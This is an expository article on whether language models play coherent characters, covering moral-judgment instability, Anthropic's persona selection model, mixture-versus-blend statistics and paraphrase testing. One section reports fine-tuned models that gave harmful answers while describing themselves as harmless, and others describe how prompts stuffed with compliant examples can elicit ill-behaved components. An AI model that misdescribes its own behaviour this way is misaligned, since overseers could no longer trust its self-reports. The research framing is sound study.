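# Incoherent and Blended Character Traits in Language Models

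## What it means to say that a language model plays a character

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these networks, and many researchers explain their behaviour by saying that the network plays a character, or persona, which is a simulated speaker with traits, values and a manner. If a chatbot has a character, a few observations of its behaviour should help to predict the rest, much as they do with a person. Incoherent behaviour makes that doubtful. Two cases from 2026 illustrate such incoherence.

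A forum user describes a quarrel with his girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him for an Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. He ends by asking whether he was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave the story to four models, and three answered that nobody was at fault. They then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", without changing the events, and the three models that had blamed nobody now blamed him.

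That edit adds a claim, so it is not a pure rewording, and a human reader might also think less of a man who wrote it. The figures for all 2,939 dilemmas in the study are a better guide. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models were given an unchanged text again. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view altered 24.3%. Some later models seem more consistent under plain paraphrase. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of equivalent dilemmas, and each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs. Ten pairs is a very small sample, but *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports similar consistency in clinical decisions. Paraphrase reversed fewer than 9% of three models'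 choices, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 3% for an exact repeat.

In the other case, a model's description of itself conflicts with its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open chat model, on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad legal advice. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and had another model grade the answers for harm. The copy trained on bad security advice gave at least one clearly harmful answer to 97% of the questions, the legal copy to 92%, and the insecure-code copy to 65%. These rates count the worst of ten answers, so a single answer is harmful less often. Yet when the researchers showed these three copies descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one, and asked which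 they resembled, all three chose the well-behaved one every time. Copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the harmful one in 96–100% of runs, so the base model's inability to answer such a question cannot explain the first three copies' choice.

Either case could mean that the network has no separate characters, that it switches between several characters, or that it plays one well-defined character with mistakes. Telling these apart requires knowing roughly how a chat model is made.

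### From predicting text to answering as the Assistant

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network's parameters until it predicts each next token well. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour. The result is a base model, which is formally a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far.

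To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This process is called sampling, and a setting called "temperature" controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries, so anyone testing whether rewording changed an answer must first measure how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

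A base model will continue a recipe or a quarrel as readily as a helpful conversation. To turn it into a chat product, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the "Assistant", and have the network generate the Assistant's turns. They then adjust the parameters again, in a stage called post-training, to make those turns more helpful and less harmful. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training of an existing network on a smaller set of examples. People outside the developer can also do it, as Weckauff and colleagues did.

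Post-training can add inconsistencies as well as remove them. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reported on experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who found that chat models leaned towards answering "no" so strongly that rephrasing a logically identical question could reverse the advice. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had this bias, but the version that was only pre-trained did not. These tests often raise the question of whether to count such a habit as part of the Assistant's character or as a fault in how the network renders it.

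### Where the idea of separate characters comes from

The usual explanation for why a text predictor would have characters is that texts have authors, and a guess about the author helps to predict the text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote each one.

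The network then generated articles, of which 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Someone who compared two of these generated articles would find contradictions and might conclude that the network had no stable beliefs. That is true of the network, but the A-type author it imitates does have stable beliefs. An O-type article can contradict itself even when the network is working correctly, because the author it reproduces is incoherent. Andreas built the separate authors into the data, so the experiment shows that a network can recover distinct characters where they exist, but it doesn't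 show how distinct the characters in real web text are. Andreas also notes that real models infer their authors less cleanly than this network does.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. They use a distinction that the pseudonymous writer janus published in 2022, between a simulator (the network and its sampling procedure) and the simulacra, or characters, that it produces. They say the network maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They warn against picturing the network as an actor who has studied one part in advance.

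Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an example. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. (Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a system that writes hidden notes before it answers could record an object there.) They think the character the user is talking to is likewise not fixed at the start.

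The separable-character picture is a simplified, stronger version of these ideas, in which a model's behaviour comes from distinct, internally coherent characters, one of which speaks at a time. This goes further than its sources do. Andreas's toy example includes incoherent authors, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any character. The strong version is still worth stating because an experiment could contradict its predictions.

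### The persona selection model

The fullest recent statement comes from the AI company Anthropic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published that February, claim no originality for the underlying idea and set out to give it a name and a definite form. It comes to four statements:

1. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over characters. This includes various hypotheses about the Assistant, who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative.
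2. Post-training updates the distribution. Each training example pairs an input x with a response y. It raises the weight of hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of the conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the chat product behaves. To predict its behaviour, ask what the Assistant would do.

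The updating has the shape of Bayes' rule. If p(c) is the weight of character c before a training example, the weight afterwards is

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) × p(y | x, c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives 95% of the weight to a careful programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 5% to a saboteur, who writes it half the time. One example of insecure code raises the saboteur's weight to about 72%, and a second raises it to about 99%. Real training adjusts parameters in small numerical steps and nobody computes these weights, so the rule is only a way of viewing the process.

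Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes the phenomenon as broadly misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may also produce statements about wanting to harm people. In Marks and colleagues' account, the saboteur would write both, so training on the code also makes the statements more likely. Costa and Vicente favour a different explanation, that such training damages the network's ability to keep characters apart.

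Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, consistent across contexts. A prompt filled with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests can make it obey the next one, which they explain by treating the examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. Nor do they claim that the simulation is perfect. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" probably does so because the network cannot count them, regardless of what the character would have wanted to say. They similarly explain some self-contradictions as failed attempts to combine conflicting expectations about the Assistant. They also leave open whether the character explains everything the model does. The possibilities range from a network that has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask to one that resembles a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs. They allow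 that some inputs make the network stop playing the character altogether.

These concessions are sensible, but they make the persona selection model hard to disprove. If the Assistant may vary with context and may also come out wrong, a single inconsistent answer is very weak evidence against the model, so any serious test has to look at the pattern across many answers. In discussing their self-flattering models, Weckauff and colleagues make the related complaint that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the character that emerges from fine-tuning will be.

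### Traits without characters

In the rival view, a model has traits rather than characters. Each trait, such as warmth, caution or readiness to cause harm, can increase or decrease independently of the others. "Character" is then a label for a region in the space of trait combinations, as "orange" is a label for a region of colours. The network doesn't need to contain anything that marks where one character ends and the next begins.

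Part of the support for the rival view comes from trait directions, which are patterns in a network's internal activity whose strength raises or lowers one trait in its output. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracts directions from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct for 385 trait scales drawn from people's ratings of fictional characters. It finds each direction by prompting the model with scenarios in which characters at opposite ends of the scale would act differently. The relations among these directions closely matched the relations among traits in human impressions of personality. This helps with the rival view's most awkward problem, explaining why chatbots usually come across as plausible people if their traits can vary separately. Traits that can be adjusted separately can still tend to occur together. However, a network that had learned thousands of whole characters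 would show the same correlations, so the match does not settle which view is right.

The models that did harm while describing themselves as harmless fit the rival view more directly. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour and the direction for self-assessment were nearly at right angles inside every model they trained. A model could therefore shift along one direction while barely moving along the other.

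Trait directions have problems too. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) draw on this research to ask which entity connected with a language model, if any, would count as a mind, and they find two persona-based answers promising. In *Persona Without Substrate*, Cheng (2026) objects that both answers rest on an inherited, unargued assumption that a given direction picks out the same content whether one prompts a model, fine-tunes it, or adds the direction to its activity while it runs. In experiments on two small models, the directions Cheng extracted from prompts did not line up with the directions in which fine-tuning moved the models. If that holds more widely, a trait may be no more clearly defined than a character.

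The two views predict the same thing for most ordinary conversations but differ on unusual cases. If characters are separate, a change of character should shift many traits at once, and combinations of traits that no character in the training text has should be rare. If traits vary separately, one trait can change without the others, and strange combinations should be easy to produce.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a character would be. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views. Realism holds that the model actually has the persona's mental states, simulationism that it simulates the persona, and fictionalism, which the paper defends, that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe role-play as a middle position, on which a model behaves to some degree like an agent with mental states without having any. Keeling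 and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend a realism that locates the character in the exchange between user and network rather than inside the network. Jonathan Birch calls the persisting companion an illusion, partly because successive replies may come from different data centres. Keeling and Street answer him with Daniel Dennett's criterion that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than listing every detail, and attributing beliefs and desires to a character does make conversations easier to predict. Incoherence matters a good deal on that criterion, since a character whose supposed values didn't help predict its next answer would not be a real pattern. It matters less to a fictionalist, because fictional characters are often inconsistent.

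### Three kinds of incoherence

The tests look for unstable values, implausible combinations of traits, and merged characters. A model's values are unstable if its verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect responses. A model whose verdicts hold steady under one such change may still have incoherent values. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training on moral argument cut from 14.3% to 6.6% the share of verdicts that flipped when the options changed order. But the rate at which the model sided with whoever told the story, even when the other party told it, fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

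A combination of traits is implausible when no person or fictional character would be likely to have it. Plausibility is easy to misjudge. Many people do harm and think well of themselves, so a model that gives harmful advice and describes itself as harmless is less bizarre than it first looks.

Researchers make merged characters by weight interpolation, or merging, which creates a new model by averaging or adding the parameters of models trained from the same starting point. With two fine-tuned versions, A and B, they can set each parameter to (1 − a) times its value in A plus a times its value in B, and vary a from 0 to 1. If A is gruff and B is kind, the model at a = 0.5 might answer gruffly on some tries and kindly on others, which would be a mixture. It might instead answer every time in a lukewarm manner unlike either, which would be a blend.

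## What a mixture, a blend and a noisy character each predict

A few replies will rarely show whether a merged model, or any model that contradicts itself, is a mixture or a blend. Four accounts cover most of the proposed explanations. Testers should write down what each one predicts before running any tests, because it is easy to find an account that fits the results afterwards.

### Four accounts of the same contradictions

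Suppose that character A is blunt and character B is tactful. A tester asks, "Would you tell a friend that her business plan is bad?" and "Would you send back an overcooked meal?" A says yes to each question with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how the predictions of the three accounts differ.

Under the mixture account, each response comes wholly from A or wholly from B, and in this example the two are equally likely. Under the blend account, there is one speaker, halfway between A and B, who says yes to either question half the time. Under the noisy-access account, there is only A, but the network renders A badly, and the wording of a question flips a quarter of A's answers. Under the last account, the character depends on the context. For example, A answers whenever the conversation is about work, and B whenever it is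 about family.

The overall share of yes answers distinguishes only the noisy character from the others. The mixture gives half of 90% plus half of 10%, which is 50%. The blend also gives 50%, and so do the context-dependent characters if half the conversations are about work. The noisy character gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%.

Asking both questions in one response is more informative, because we can then count how often the answers agree. If A is speaking, both answers are yes with probability 0.81 and both are no with probability 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. The same holds for B with yes and no swapped, so the mixture also gives 82%. The blend gives 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%, and A with noise gives 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

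| Account | Yes overall | Agreement within one response | Agreement between separate calls | Chance of yes after three yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of A and B | 50% | 82% | 50% | 90% |
| Even blend | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A with noise | 70% | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Context-dependent | 90% at work, 10% in family matters | 82% | 82% in the same context, 18% across contexts | 90% at work, 10% in family matters |

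These figures assume that a given speaker's two answers are independent, so that one doesn't help predict the other. Latent class analysis, the standard statistical method for sorting people into hidden groups by their answers, makes the same assumption, as *Regularized Latent Class Analysis for Polytomous Item Responses* explains. The assumption can fail, for example when two questions are so similar that any speaker, including a blend, will give matching answers. The tester should therefore choose questions whose answers are related only through the speaker's character.

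A blend also need not be halfway between A and B on every question. A speaker with A's frankness with friends and B's meekness in restaurants might say yes 90% of the time to the question about the business plan and 10% of the time to the one about the meal. The average is again 50%, but the two answers agree only 18% of the time. Pooling results over questions hides this difference, so testers should record the rate for each question separately.

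The tester can separate the mixture from the context-dependent account by holding the situation constant and repeating the call. Under the context-dependent account, A gives every answer in separate calls about work, and any two answers agree 82% of the time. Under the mixture, they agree 50% of the time, because each call may bring a different character. It can be hard to know which feature of the situation matters. If the user's tone selects the character and the tester varies only the topic, a perfectly reliable pair of context-dependent characters will look like a mixture.

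### When noise looks like a second character

If wording causes the errors, taking the majority answer over several wordings should reduce them. Each answer from the noisy version of A is yes with probability 0.7, so the majority over nine independent wordings is yes about 90% of the time, and over 25 wordings about 98% of the time. With the mixture or the even blend, the majority over separate calls is equally likely to be yes or no, however many wordings the tester tries.

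Voting across versions of a question works only if the errors are independent. Nine light paraphrases may all share the phrase that causes the error. A bias towards answering "no", like the one Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in chat models, pushes every version in the same direction, so voting can't remove it. Pairing each question with its opposite ("would you keep quiet about the business plan?") exposes such a bias.

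A stable majority is also weaker evidence for a hidden A than it seems, because a single, fairly blunt speaker whose true yes rate is 70% would produce the same 70%, 58% and majorities. Repeating each exact wording many times can tell the two apart. If wording flips A's answers, about three quarters of the wordings will have a yes rate near 90% and the rest a rate near 10%. The fairly blunt speaker will have a rate of about 70% on every wording. Many studies of paraphrase consistency sample each wording only once, which makes this comparison impossible.

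An error that affects a whole response is harder to tell apart from a mixture. Suppose that a hostile tone in the prompt flips all of A's answers, and that a quarter of prompts have that tone. When flipped, A says yes 10% of the time, just as B does. The "noisy" model then behaves identically to a mixture of 75% A and 25% B, and two answers in one response agree 82% of the time. A tester can't distinguish the two descriptions from the answers to these two questions, and would have to ask about other traits to see whether the flipped A resembles a tactful person there too or merely gives wrong answers.

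### The mixture formula

In general, let x be the text so far, y a possible response, and c a character. The mixture account then says that

P(y | x) = Σ w_c(x) × P(y | x, c),

where the sum runs over all the characters and the weights w_c(x) add up to 1. Each term is the chance that character c is speaking multiplied by the chance that c would respond with y. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave an early formal version. They wrote a model's distribution over text as a weighted sum of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and used it to study how a prompt can bring out behaviour that training has made rare.

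The weights change as the conversation proceeds. If w_c is the starting weight of character c, and P_c(x) is the probability that c's component gives to the whole text so far, the current weight is

w_c(x) = w_c × P_c(x) / Σ w_k × P_k(x),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all characters k. This is Bayes' rule again, as in the persona selection model's picture of training, but here the parameters stay fixed and only the text grows.

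Character A is nine times as likely as character B to say yes, so each yes multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and each no divides them by nine. The odds are 9 to 1 after one yes, 81 to 1 after two and 729 to 1 after three. The chance that the next answer is yes rises from 50% at the start to 82%, 89% and 89.9%.

A mixture predicts that contradictions fade within a conversation, if each answer is compared with the majority of earlier ones. The chance that an answer contradicts that majority is 18% after one answer, 12% after three, and just under 11% after five. It never falls below 10%, because A and B each depart from their usual answer that often. Comparing each answer only with the one just before it shows no fading, because any two answers from the same conversation agree 82% of the time, however late they come.

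Because the odds multiply, a few answers can overcome a small starting weight. If A began with a weight of one in a million, seven yes answers in a row would make A the more likely speaker. Wolf and colleagues prove more generally that the prompt length needed to guarantee such a switch grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity, provided the two components remain distinguishable.

The model's own replies also count as evidence. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a racist statement and gets a refusal. The refusal is now part of the text. Because it is more likely to have come from the well-behaved component, it raises that component's weight for the rest of the conversation.

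A network that draws A or B once and keeps to it gives the same probabilities for whole conversations as one that never chooses and updates its weights on A and B after each answer, so the formula doesn't require a choice at the start. The two differ only when a reply is regenerated, as in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. After a single yes, a system that had drawn A at the start would answer as A on every retry, while one that had only updated its weights would answer as B on a tenth of them.

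The context-dependent account is a special case of the formula, in which the opening of the conversation already pushes one weight close to 1. In an ordinary mixture, no weight is close to 1 until the character has spoken. Real models could fall anywhere between these cases, and the persona selection model allows for both, so it is useful to report how close a given opening brings one weight to 1.

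### Separate calls and shared conversations

Most evaluations ask each question in a separate call, with no memory of the others. This is good practice for many purposes because it stops one answer from influencing the next, but it makes a mixture look like a blend. A mixture draws a new character for each call, so its answers to the two questions agree half the time, just as a blend's would. Running ten thousand separate calls would estimate that 50% precisely but would not distinguish a mixture from a blend.

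Researchers who use language models to simulate human subjects face the same problem. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) treat a base model as a mixture over all the speakers who might have written the text so far. A short description, such as an age and an occupation, fits many people, so if two runs from the same description each reveal further traits, those traits will probably conflict. Kang and colleagues argue that the experimenter has then sampled two different people who both fit the description, and that the model has not made an error. They recommend adding each newly revealed trait to the prompt before asking anything else, or starting from a long life story that few people could share.

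It is less clear that this applies to chat models. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model one voice that hardly depends on the context, so the model is no longer a simple mixture over speakers. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models gave about as much probability to what people had written next as to their own continuations, while the post-trained versions gave much more to their own. This gap fits a collapse to a single voice, but a mixture that had narrowed to two or three similar Assistants would also produce it. The base models' good match to human text also doesn't show that they keep speakers apart internally, since a model could match the overall distribution in other ways. A particular chat model would therefore need to be tested to see whether it still behaves as a mixture.

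The test needs several answers from one conversation, but a network trained to continue text may repeat the answers already in that conversation. Suppose the model is an even blend that copies its previous answer 64% of the time and answers afresh otherwise. Its two answers then agree 82% of the time (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5), the same rate the mixture predicts.

As a control, the tester writes the Assistant's first answer by hand and lets the model answer only the next question. This can separate staying in character from repeating the previous word. The tester first asks whether the speaker would keep quiet about a friend's bad business plan, and fills in the blunt answer, "no". The next question is about the overcooked meal, where the blunt answer is "yes". Under the mixture, the first answer raises the odds of A to 9 to 1, so the model should answer "yes" 82% of the time. Under the copying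 blend, it should tend to repeat the "no" and answer "yes" only 18% of the time. Under a blend without copying, the rate should stay at 50%.

Two further comparisons are worth the small amount of extra work. The first uses a pre-written "yes" to a question on which A and B do not differ, such as whether Paris is in France. Under the mixture, this should not affect later answers, so any rise in later yes answers measures copying. The second uses a pre-written answer that reveals the character without using "yes" or "no", such as a blunt remark about the user's spelling. If this also changes the answer about the meal, the change cannot be due to copying a yes or no.

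The model might never have produced a pre-written answer itself, and an unfamiliar style may push the conversation towards a character who would not otherwise have appeared. Testers can reduce this risk by taking the replies from the model's earlier outputs. They can then put the same blunt reply and the same tactful reply before every later question, in random order, so that the two sets of conversations differ systematically only in the character the reply suggests.

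### Can any pattern of answers refute the mixture?

If a mixture can contain unlimited characters, no pattern of answers can rule it out. Ten yes/no questions, for example, have 1,024 possible sets of answers. We can define one character for each set, who always gives exactly those answers, and weight each character by how often its set occurs. This mixture reproduces the data perfectly, whatever the data are. Even an even blend can be described as a mixture of 1,024 equally likely characters whose answers never vary.

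Wolf and colleagues note that a model's distribution can always be written as a sum of components, for example one for each source of training text. They also say that there is no natural way to extract the components from a given model, so their experiments use fine-tuned models as stand-ins. This is reasonable for proving what follows if suitable components exist, but it means that their formula is not evidence that a network contains characters.

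The mixture hypothesis is easier to test when the number of characters is small. A mixture of two characters answering ten yes-or-no questions has 21 adjustable numbers: a yes rate for each character on each question, and one weight. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and 1,023 of their frequencies can vary freely, so the mixture could easily fail to fit. The test is weaker with fewer questions. With three questions, the mixture has seven adjustable numbers and the data have seven free frequencies. With two, the mixture has five adjustable numbers and the data have only three free frequencies. The 82% in the example could be evidence for or against the mixture only because the yes rates of A and B were known in advance. A tester has to establish such rates separately, for instance by prompting the model to play each character.

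Even a good fit may not identify the characters. A mixture of three other characters can give almost the same results as A and B. One always says yes (weight 32%), one always says no (32%), and one tosses a coin for each answer (36%). The overall yes rate is again 50%, and two answers agree 82% of the time. A third question doesn't help, since every combination of three answers has the same probability under both mixtures. The mixtures differ only when a fourth question is added, and the difference is small. All four answers agree in 65.6% of responses from A and B and in 68.5% of responses from the other three, so telling the mixtures apart would take a thousand responses or more.

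A mixture of only a few characters also limits how a model's answers can change between contexts. Suppose that on another question A says yes 80% of the time and B 30%. If the model says yes to the business-plan question 74% of the time under a new prompt, the weight on A must be 0.8, and the yes rate on the other question has to be 70%. A result of 40% would count against a mixture of these two characters. With two characters, a single weight has to fit the yes rates on all the questions under a given prompt, so each new prompt is another test of the account.

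Another way to make the picture testable is to require that the characters resemble people or fictional figures in the training text. The 1,024 rigid characters clearly fail this requirement. But it rules out less than it seems to, because the training text contains muddled people as well as consistent ones, and Andreas's toy encyclopedia had authors who believed both sides of every contradiction. A tester who looks for a resemblance after seeing the answers will usually find one. It is safer to name the candidates before seeing the answers, or to have judges who do not know the hypothesis compare the profiles with those of real people.

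The most demanding requirement is that the characters predict untested traits. The tester estimates the weights from half the questions and uses them to predict the answers to the other half. If the answers about business plans and overcooked meals identify A, and A is a recognisable blunt person, then the model should also be sparing with praise and quick to point out a mistake. A character invented to fit the first half gives no basis for predicting the second. This test is also the best way to tell whether a flipped A is noise or a second character.

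### Separate classes or continuous traits

Passing these tests would still leave the rival view from the previous section, on which a model has traits that vary continuously and no separate characters. Psychologists have argued for decades over the same question about people, for instance whether depression is a distinct condition or the far end of a scale. Their statistical experience is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle it from correlations. A model with K separate classes and a model with K−1 continuous factors can imply exactly the same covariances, as Molenaar and von Eye set out in 1994 in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables*. (A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.)

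The two-character example shows why. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the covariance between the two answers under the mixture is the product of the weights times the product of the gaps between A and B, or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. If there are instead no characters, only a continuous trait, bluntness, that varies from response to response with a variance of 1, and each answer depends on it with a strength of 0.4, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4, also 0.16. In general, the average profiles of K characters are K points, which always lie in a space of at most K−1 dimensions, as two points lie on a line and three on a plane. At most K−1 factors are therefore needed to reproduce all the covariances that the differences between characters create.

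Factor analysis, a common way to study the personality of language models, works from covariances or correlations, so finding that one factor accounts for a model's answers does not rule out two characters. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a study of how people respond to meaningless survey questions, simulated 200 sets of answers from four unordered classes, each with its own habit of responding. A single-factor model fitted the answers perfectly, as if they were positions on a scale, although no scale existed.

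The equivalence has limits. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (Halpin, Dolan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the two kinds of model generally give different estimates when they are fitted to the full distribution of scores instead of the covariances alone. When the data come from one normally distributed factor, a model with two normally distributed classes underestimates the covariances. The full distribution therefore contains information that the covariances leave out, so a tester should keep every individual response.

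In the running example, the difference shows up when each response answers ten questions of the same kind and we count the yes answers. The mixture mostly gives counts near nine or near one, and gives exactly five in only 0.15% of responses. The even blend gives exactly five in 25% of responses. If bluntness varies continuously and every yes rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, each count from zero to ten occurs in about 9% of responses. Real results will be less clean, especially if A and B differ less than they do here, because two broad peaks in the counts soon merge into one.

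The question may also have no sharp answer. In *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) propose that a structure is category-like if the members of each category are alike and the categories differ in kind, and dimension-like if the members vary and the categories differ only in amount. They allow for degrees and hybrids. By this standard, A and B are poor examples of separate characters because they differ only in how blunt they are. Two characters who cared about different things, and who each varied little, would make a better case for the separable-character picture.

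In *Kinds versus continua*, Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) review the psychological methods for telling kinds from continua and conclude that the two are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities. They suggest following individuals over time and intervening experimentally. Both are much easier with a language model than with a patient, because a tester can return to the same point in a conversation thousands of times.

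In one such experiment, the tester writes five blunt replies and five tactful ones into the history, then asks two new questions. If only A and B exist, the ten replies leave the odds between them even, but one of the two must still give both new answers, so those answers agree 82% of the time. If bluntness is a continuous trait that could start anywhere from 0 to 1, the ten replies point to a speaker near the middle, and the new answers agree only 54% of the time. The experiment's weakness is that both A and B would be very unlikely to produce this history. A network might respond to it with a third, erratic character, so the tester should also try milder histories, such as two blunt replies and two tactful ones.

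## Measuring whether values survive rewording

A character who opposes euthanasia should oppose it whether someone asks for her opinion, her view or a rating from 1 to 5. To find out whether a model's values survive rewording, a tester asks one question in many versions, repeats each version many times, and works out how much of the variation in the answers comes from the wording and how much from chance. Few published studies do all of this, which is one reason some report coherent values and others report noise.

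### Writing versions that ask the same thing

The tester writes roughly ten paraphrases of each question and has people who don't know the hypothesis check them. A good question to ask them is whether a sensible person could answer two versions differently without contradicting herself.

Supposed paraphrases often don't ask the same question. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Annotators judged that only 69% of the German, Chinese and Japanese paraphrase sets asked the same thing throughout. The English paraphrases seem better, since two of the authors reviewed 657 on controversial topics and removed only three. One removed pair asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship and whether offering one is the government's responsibility.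 A person or a model could consistently say yes to one and no to the other.

Large studies usually don't have people check the paraphrases. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write about 265,000 paraphrases of ordinary test questions. They argue that the paraphrases are good because the number of different answers a model gives rises steadily as paraphrases are added. But that number can never fall when a paraphrase is added, so bad paraphrases would produce the same rise. They acknowledge that the paraphrases still need manual checks.

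The tester should also reverse the order of the answer options, and ask for both a one-word answer and a long one. Some versions should reverse the meaning of the question, so that a consistent model has to change its answer. Without these reversed versions, a model that ignores the question can get a perfect score for consistency. The six weakest of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested have almost identical scores of about 24% on four-option questions, which is what we would see if each always picked the same option number.

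It is best to test every wording in both orders at both lengths, so that the tester can estimate the effect of each change separately. Ten wordings then make 40 versions, and 20 samples of each make 800 calls per question, which take little compute if the question is short.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Suppose that a model says yes to wording j with probability p_j, and that p̄ is the average of these probabilities over all the wordings. The variance of a single answer (with yes as 1 and no as 0) then splits into two parts:

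p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + average of (p_j − p̄)².

The term containing p_j(1 − p_j) is the variance from sampling, which remains when the wording stays the same. The term containing (p_j − p̄)² is the variance from wording. The table applies the formula to three invented models, each asked one question in five wordings.

| Model | Probability of yes on each wording | Variance from sampling | Variance from wording | Two repeats of one wording agree | Two different wordings agree |
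|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-bound | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 100% | 40% |
| Undecided | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| In between | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.135 | 79% | 45% |

All three models answer yes 60% of the time, with a total variance of 0.24. Phrasing determines every answer the wording-bound model gives and has no effect on the undecided one. But a study that sampled each wording once would find that different wordings agree about half the time in every case, and might conclude that all three models are equally sensitive to phrasing. The wording-bound model could be one firm character that the network portrays badly, or two characters brought out by different phrasings. The undecided model could be a single character with no firm opinion, or a mixture of characters, with one drawn anew for each call.

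A tester has to estimate the probabilities from samples, and small samples exaggerate the effect of wording. If the undecided model answers many wordings three times each, the observed yes rates will range from 0 to 1 by chance. Their variance will be about 0.08, a third of the total, even though wording has no effect. With 20 samples per wording, this false variance falls to about 0.012. The tester can correct for it by subtracting the average of r(1 − r)/(n − 1) from the variance of the observed yes rates, where r is the observed yes rate on a wording and n is the number of samples per wording.

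Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, doesn't solve the problem. A model whose probabilities of answering yes to five wordings were 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 would then answer yes three times and no twice, like the wording-bound model. Yet at a temperature of 1, wording would account for well under 1% of the variance in its answers. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the answer probabilities directly, which some providers allow.

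Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's exact repeats serve the same purpose more simply. These repeats changed about as many verdicts as their trivial edits did.

### What paraphrase tests have found

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), an influential early test, found that rewording a request could reverse a model's answer. It used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and reworded only the request, not the propositions, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B with 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

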